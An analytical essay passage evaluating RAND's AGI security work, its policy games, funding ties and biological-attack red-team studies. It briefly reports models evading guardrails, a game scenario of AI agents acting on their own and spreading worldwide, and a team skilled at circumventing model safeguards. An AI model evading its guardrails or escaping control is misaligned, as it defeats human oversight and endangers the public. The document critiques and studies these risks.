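Mitre chose his examples well, especially the two about computer security. The extreme versions have not happened, and Klare reports no decisive cyberattack and no AI that its makers could not switch off. RAND was not the only organization to anticipate such risks. OpenAI set up a team in 2023 to stop AI from going rogue, as The Washington Times (2025) noted in its report on the hearing.

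The list is most useful for showing that a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Mitre stressed this in a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Rushing to build the wonder weapon first would increase instability, and spreading AI quickly through the economy and the armed forces would give more amateurs access to it. Mitre offered the five problems to the Pentagon as a way to check its next National Defense Strategy, but he did not say how to weigh them against each other.

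At the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, said the Pentagon needed partners "moving at breakneck speed". He had just come from a closed meeting with military agencies, so he may not have been responding to Mitre. Still, a senator who wants to go faster can find plenty of support in the first two problems and postpone dealing with the fifth.

### The "Day After AGI" games

RAND also has officials work through these problems in games. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says the centre has run hundreds of these "Day After" games. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In the version for national security officials, they play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a RAND facilitator plays the national security adviser. The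 crisis is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise like the present. An expert briefs the players, they debate what to recommend, and then a second briefing describes how the crisis has worsened.

In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin takes over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Players who blamed China treated the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move on Taiwan, while those who blamed terrorists wanted a coalition that included China. A week later in the game, players learned that AI agents were acting on their own and spreading through computer systems worldwide. The best response was to work with China at once to lock down networks, which would be very hard for a government that had already mobilised against China. The players therefore wanted better ways of tracing an attack and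 measures that make sense whoever is responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

This is a good use of a game, because the conflict between the responses is easy to miss on paper. But 33 of the 50 players in the four runs in the spring and summer of 2025 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one run consisted entirely of current and former government people. Serving officials did take part, including Trump administration political appointees.

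*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), the largest report on the games, came out on 16 November 2026. Sytsma and three RAND colleagues drew on 26 games about economic crises, held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly all of them, the players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers too fast for existing safety nets, and the report concludes that the disruption could outpace "every tool the government currently has". The games show what informed people fear when RAND gives them an economic crisis to manage, but they are poor evidence of how likely that crisis is, since RAND wrote it into the scenario and the groups' views are not independent forecasts.

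Smith and colleagues' reason for the games departs from RAND's advice in 2023, when Alstott asked for rules before anything went wrong. Smith and colleagues doubt that the government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They expect it to act through "crises and specific incidents", so they want plans ready beforehand. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) makes the same case from history. The attacks of September 11 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine each upended what an administration had meant to do.

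### Is it the wrong race?

Some people think all this rests on a mistaken view of how technology changes the balance of power. On the day Alstott testified in September 2023, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding told another Senate committee that a country's ability to spread a technology matters as well as its ability to invent it. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) argued that by this measure China was "far from being a science and technology superpower". If Ding is right, there may be no moment at which one country wins, and a government preparing for that moment will neglect the slow work of spreading AI to ordinary firms and offices.

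The division has published this objection itself. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that national security circles are training for a sprint to AGI when they should be preparing for a "diffusion marathon". Mitre accepts part of the objection. In describing his second problem, he says that adopting a new technology usually matters more than being first to the breakthrough. He still lists the wonder weapon, but only as something that AGI might make possible.

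A harder objection is that framing AGI as a security problem could help produce the race that RAND warns about. Mitre himself told the senators that states' beliefs about a first-mover advantage could matter as much as the technology. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in another of RAND's games, players who thought AGI would give such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. If that belief sways players in a two-hour exercise, testimony about decisive weapons may have some of the same effect on the committee that oversees the Pentagon.

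RAND replies that security also requires restraint between rivals. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives, and that this depends on a sufficiently stable global security architecture. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that cooperation against the spread of AGI becomes possible once the players share risks such as misuse and loss of control. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House also published a collection of essays, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). It is unclear whether officials who hear about both AGI's potential as a weapon and the need for a security architecture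 will remember the latter.

### What did the Trump administration take up?

In 2025 the Trump administration adopted very little of what RAND had recommended for companies. Six months after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump issued an Action Plan that, as Klare describes it, treated AI as a race, mainly with China, that America would win by dismantling "unnecessary regulatory barriers". The plan shared the theme of a race with Mitre and Predd, but used it to argue for leaving companies alone.

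The directives of June 2026 were more cautious. Under Trump's executive order of 2 June, the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough for the voluntary testing. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry can find and fix software flaws together, which partly resembles the safe harbour Alstott wanted. The memorandum of 6 June directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster but test it rigorously. It also bans using advanced AI to surveil Americans unlawfully and lets the government drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy.

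Klare and Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, both explain the change without mentioning RAND. Goldman attributes it mainly to Mythos and the fear of what hackers could do with it. Klare adds evidence of models evading their guardrails, and a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The dispute began in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models to run autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". The memorandum's clause on suppliers plainly comes from that dispute.

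In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said that future models should be released only after they had been "proven safe", like a drug. His proposal resembles Alstott's comparison with rocket launches, and it went further than the voluntary order that followed. But Hassett named Mythos as the reason, and regulators already require some products to pass tests before release, so he would not have needed RAND to suggest the idea.

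As Smith and colleagues had expected, policy changed when an incident forced it to. The episode also makes RAND's influence harder to find, because an alarming model was enough to change the course of an administration that had spent a year rejecting this kind of advice. RAND's work could still have influenced the details if someone in the White House had looked for a plan and found one of RAND's, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

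Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" by 4 October 2026. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence leads it and that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead it treats advanced AI as a national security problem, as Mitre had urged, and the membership resembles the committee that participants play in RAND's games. No document or official has connected RAND with the force. The known link between RAND's AGI work and this administration is that its appointees played in the 2025 games, though RAND has not named them.

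## Is its work independent, and is it good?

Whether officials should take RAND's advice on AI depends partly on who pays for it. Critics most often name Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Grant pages from Open Philanthropy (such as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*) and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures (such as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*), list seven gifts to RAND since April 2023, totaling $46 million. Of that, $32 million falls under Open Philanthropy's work on advanced AI and $14 million under biosecurity.

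| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two purposes, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies |
| By May 2024 | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Emerging technology fellowships and research |
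| After July 2024 | $6 million | TASP |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four purposes as in October 2023 |

Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend all seven gifts, whereas a client that commissions research usually agrees on a question with the researchers first. Some of the money went to things only loosely connected with AI. This arrangement makes it harder for the donor to dictate a conclusion, but it relies heavily on the judgment of one man, whom the donor had picked. Explaining its April 2023 gift, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had been "impressed with Matheny's past work". Since the money came in instalments, Matheny also had reason to spend each one in a way that would please the people deciding on the next.

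RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from government, so these gifts are well under a tenth of its revenue. They probably matter far more to the division, though it's unclear how much more. RAND could lose Open Philanthropy's funding and carry on much as before, but TASP, which received $6 million in a single gift, might have struggled without that funding.

### Ties to Anthropic

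In his September 2024 letter, Cruz accused RAND of "personal and financial connections" to companies that stood to gain from Executive Order 14110. He wrote that Matheny was one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND, had recently left OpenAI's board. He also cited $16 million that Open Philanthropy had given RAND in 2023. He added that Open Philanthropy also supports the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had Matheny on its board and places AI staff in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND.

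The claim about the trust was out of date. Cruz cited Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a page from September 2023 that lists Matheny among the first trustees, who serve one-year terms. Matheny stepped down that December, nine months before Cruz wrote, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

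Correcting the date does not answer the charge, because Matheny was still a trustee when RAND helped with the executive order. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they were due to gain the power to elect most of its board. So while RAND was advising the government, Matheny had a formal role at one of the companies the government was deciding how to regulate. He also co-wrote RAND's interim report on protecting model weights that autumn. His resignation removed the conflict, but he did not resign until after Biden had signed the order.

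Some of Cruz's other links are stronger than others. McCauley was one of the directors who fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, so she is unlikely to be acting for the company. The $16 million figure is correct. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, but Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. By 2025 his stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million, and he transferred it to his charity that year to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner.

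Cruz overlooked a closer tie. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended both of the 2023 gifts, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, when he left to focus on Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. So in October 2023, a foundation financed by an early investor in Anthropic gave RAND $10.5 million. An Anthropic director had recommended the gift, and an Anthropic trustee could spend it as he saw fit. No evidence suggests that any of them asked for a favour to the company, but RAND could hardly expect outsiders to ignore the arrangement.

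It is harder to see what Anthropic would have gained. Cruz thought the order protected established companies from competition, but its reporting threshold exempted small developers and applied to the largest ones, including Anthropic. Alstott's proposal to let the government hold back unsafe models would also have affected the leading laboratories first. This counts against Cruz's theory but doesn't refute it, because a company might still welcome rules that it could afford to follow and later rivals could not.

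The Washington Examiner's charge is more about Matheny's hiring of Buchanan at the White House than about RAND. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. But the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying a White House official. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

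The newspaper also points out that donors often support people who already agree with them. This is the most plausible account of Open Philanthropy's relationship with RAND, and in some ways it is more awkward for RAND than bribery would be, because RAND's safeguards are not designed for it. Alstott lists them in a footnote to his testimony: quality review of research publications, staff training, screening of projects for conflicts, and disclosure of who paid. These could catch a researcher who bends a finding to suit a client, but they do much less about a donor who enlarges one school of thought by paying for more of its work. Alstott also notes there that testimony "is not a research publication", so what RAND's staff tell Congress does not get the full review.

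### Effective altruism

The school of thought is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Part of the movement prioritizes preventing an AI catastrophe. VentureBeat reported in December 2023 that all five people who wrote RAND's interim report on model weights, including Matheny, Alstott and Nevo, had strong connections to the movement, and that Open Philanthropy had helped fund the report.

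Nevo replied that until recently effective altruists had been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anybody with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. He complained that Politico had used a "conspiratorial tone" about RAND's advice to policymakers, when giving such advice "is literally what we do". Both points are fair, but a group of like-minded people may still neglect the same things. Critics of effective altruism say it draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

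Views at RAND as a whole are more varied than those of its AI leadership. In his letter, Cruz attacks RAND for studying misinformation, one of the subjects that effective altruists supposedly crowd out. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that neither effective altruism nor its pro-acceleration opposite was "particularly helpful". He said RAND was not set up to let anyone push an ideology. Posard was defending his employer, but his public criticism of its president's beliefs is some evidence for what he said.

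### A complaint from the House

The quality of the research was criticized in the same month as its funding. On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to the director of NIST about the new AI Safety Institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, reports their complaint that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not improved through expert criticism. They wanted NIST to award its research money openly and hold recipients to ordinary scientific standards. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* adds that they worried about invalid evaluation methods and research hidden by corporate secrecy.

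A congressional committee's written warning to NIST did not name RAND in its main text, but a footnote cited RAND's recent report on AI and biological attacks as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review, according to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023). NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that they meant to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition. Two anonymous sources told Politico that RAND was one of them. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. RAND did not respond to questions about a partnership.

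The committee had called Matheny as an expert witness that June, so it was not generally hostile to RAND. Its complaint was also reasonable. The report in the footnote was preliminary, and RAND had promoted it in its newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) on 17 October, two weeks before Biden signed the executive order. The report described how teams posing as attackers had questioned language models, the technology behind chatbots, in fictional scenarios. It did not include a comparison showing whether the models had made the attackers any more dangerous.

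### What the experiment found

RAND published that comparison in January 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers worked on four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan of attack. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their differences at a two-day meeting, and scored them again.

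RAND combined the scores for biology and operations using a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other gets 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5. This suits the problem because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the teams without it averaged 3.52. No plan reached the range RAND called satisfactory. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time, so the experiment gave no evidence that the models helped.

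RAND drew a broad conclusion from a small experiment, though. Mouton and colleagues say they could have detected a difference of about one point, but would have needed a sample ten times as large to detect a difference of 0.22. Their figures imply a margin of error of roughly one point either way, so AI could have lowered the average score by as much as 1.2 points or raised it by as much as 0.8. They nevertheless concluded that planning an attack was "beyond the capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023. The chat logs give this conclusion some support, because one model refused so many questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web.

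Three extra teams showed how much the scores depended on who was on the team. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they came last and third from last despite having AI. The third was made up of people skilled at getting round models' safeguards, and it scored highest of all 15 teams. However, its high score seems to have come from careful reading of published research. Only four judges scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

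The experiment covered planning, not laboratory work, and tested only models with safeguards. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) objected that RAND had announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack, a claim that may be broader than a study of planning alone can support. RAND's quality review also missed an arithmetic error. The report gives 36 biological attacks out of 209,706 terrorist attacks as 0.0001 percent, but the correct figure is about 0.017 percent.

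### The testimony and the result

In September 2023, Alstott told the Senate that existing AI could help terrorists cause a pandemic, at every stage from conception to implementation. The experiment does not strictly contradict him, because a model can assist an attacker without adding anything to what a search engine provides. But senators deciding whether to regulate AI needed to know what it added, and RAND's own evidence later showed no effect. The experiment also could not have supported his claim about implementation, because it did not test that stage. It was still under way when he testified, with at least one team questioning a model three days later.

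Alstott should have been more careful, since he knew the experiment was unfinished. The timing also hurt RAND's credibility, because the worrying testimony and the preliminary report came before the executive order and the reassuring result came three months after it.

On the other hand, RAND published the result under the division's name, although it undercut a senior colleague and gave no support to a fear that its donor takes seriously. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) promoted it to the same newsletter readers. A contributor to the effective altruism movement's newsletter then publicised it in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, partly because they thought they had relayed earlier claims about the danger. The study's publication suggests that Open Philanthropy's money was not buying conclusions.

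### A different answer for newer models

Mouton warned when the study came out that later models might close the gap, according to DailyAI. Two RAND experts, Brent and McKelvey, now think they have. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they conclude that three models from 2024 could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They reject the common assumption that such work requires tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn in the lab and cannot easily put into words. They think much of this knowledge can be put into words and that a model can provide it.

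They based this conclusion on a historical case and their own dialogues with the models. Unlike Mouton and colleagues, they did not compare people with AI to people without it. RAND's answer changed from "beyond" the models to "already capable", but its method changed too, so nobody can tell from these two papers how much of the difference comes from better models. A dialogue can show that a model gives accurate instructions, but not that a beginner would manage to follow them, which is what people who believe in tacit knowledge doubt.

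Outside opinion moved in the same direction, though unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found that evidence of risk had grown since May 2024 and that large-scale risks from near-future models were becoming hard to rule out, but noted that much of the important evidence was confidential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) still cited RAND's earlier work, along with other studies and a US commission, for the view that AI added no meaningful risk as of late 2024. RAND's work could not support a claim about late 2024 because it had tested models from the summer of 2023.

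A researcher at the University of Virginia praised Brent and McKelvey's discussion of tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), but chose not to examine their methods and results.

By 2026 RAND was mostly writing about how to counter AI-enabled biological threats. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that drew up countermeasures and ways to implement them. In August RAND proposed nine strategies, including restricting some biological datasets and software and improving public health preparedness as a deterrent, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Axios notes that some of those tools and datasets are also behind promising medical advances. The case for restricting them therefore depends on how much AI adds to the danger,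 which a list of countermeasures cannot show.

RAND has also published biosecurity work in outside journals. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) appeared in Nature as a commentary. Commentaries do not face the same review as research papers, so it only partly answers the House members' complaint.

### Who is judging?

Most public judgments of RAND's AI work come from people with something at stake, and many are about effective altruism rather than the work itself. The harshest comment on method in Politico's report came from an anonymous policy specialist at a large technology company, who said that people worried about existential risk had no benchmarks and did not meet the standards of measurement science. That company might have been subject to the rules RAND was proposing. Rumman Chowdhury complained more generally of "AI governance hype"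 and of ideology presented in scientific language. She co-founded Humane Intelligence, an AI nonprofit with its own view of which AI risks deserve measurement.

In January 2024, VentureBeat interviewed two sceptics from companies that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Nick Frosst of Cohere said his company protected its model weights for business reasons and that he did not think language models were an existential threat. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs doubted that weights were the main thing bad actors needed, and saw both "thoughtful attention" and "less grounded fear-mongering" among effective altruists. Both companies sell language models and would benefit from lighter regulation.

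Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, rejected the idea that effective altruists had duped officials. He said people at the Pentagon had been working on AI risk long before the movement arrived in Washington. Beall had reason to emphasize officials' own work, because he had helped set up the Pentagon's AI centre and his company, Gladstone AI, sells AI testing and training to the government. If he is right, RAND deserves less blame and less credit for the government's concern about AI.

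Ian Bremmer, whose firm Eurasia Group sells advice on political risk, thought it wrong to assume that people who wanted to secure model weights had purely cynical business motives. But he said that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk looks insignificant.

CSET, a think tank that works on the same subjects, could judge RAND's work, but it also has ties to Matheny and Open Philanthropy. Google and Anthropic use RAND's security levels, which suggests the companies find them useful, though Anthropic also helped with the research.

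None of these people set out to evaluate the division's work as a whole. That would require sampling its reports, having specialists without ties to RAND or its donors check the methods, and asking officials which reports they had used and what they would have done without them. The donors could pay for such a review, as long as somebody else chose the reviewers.
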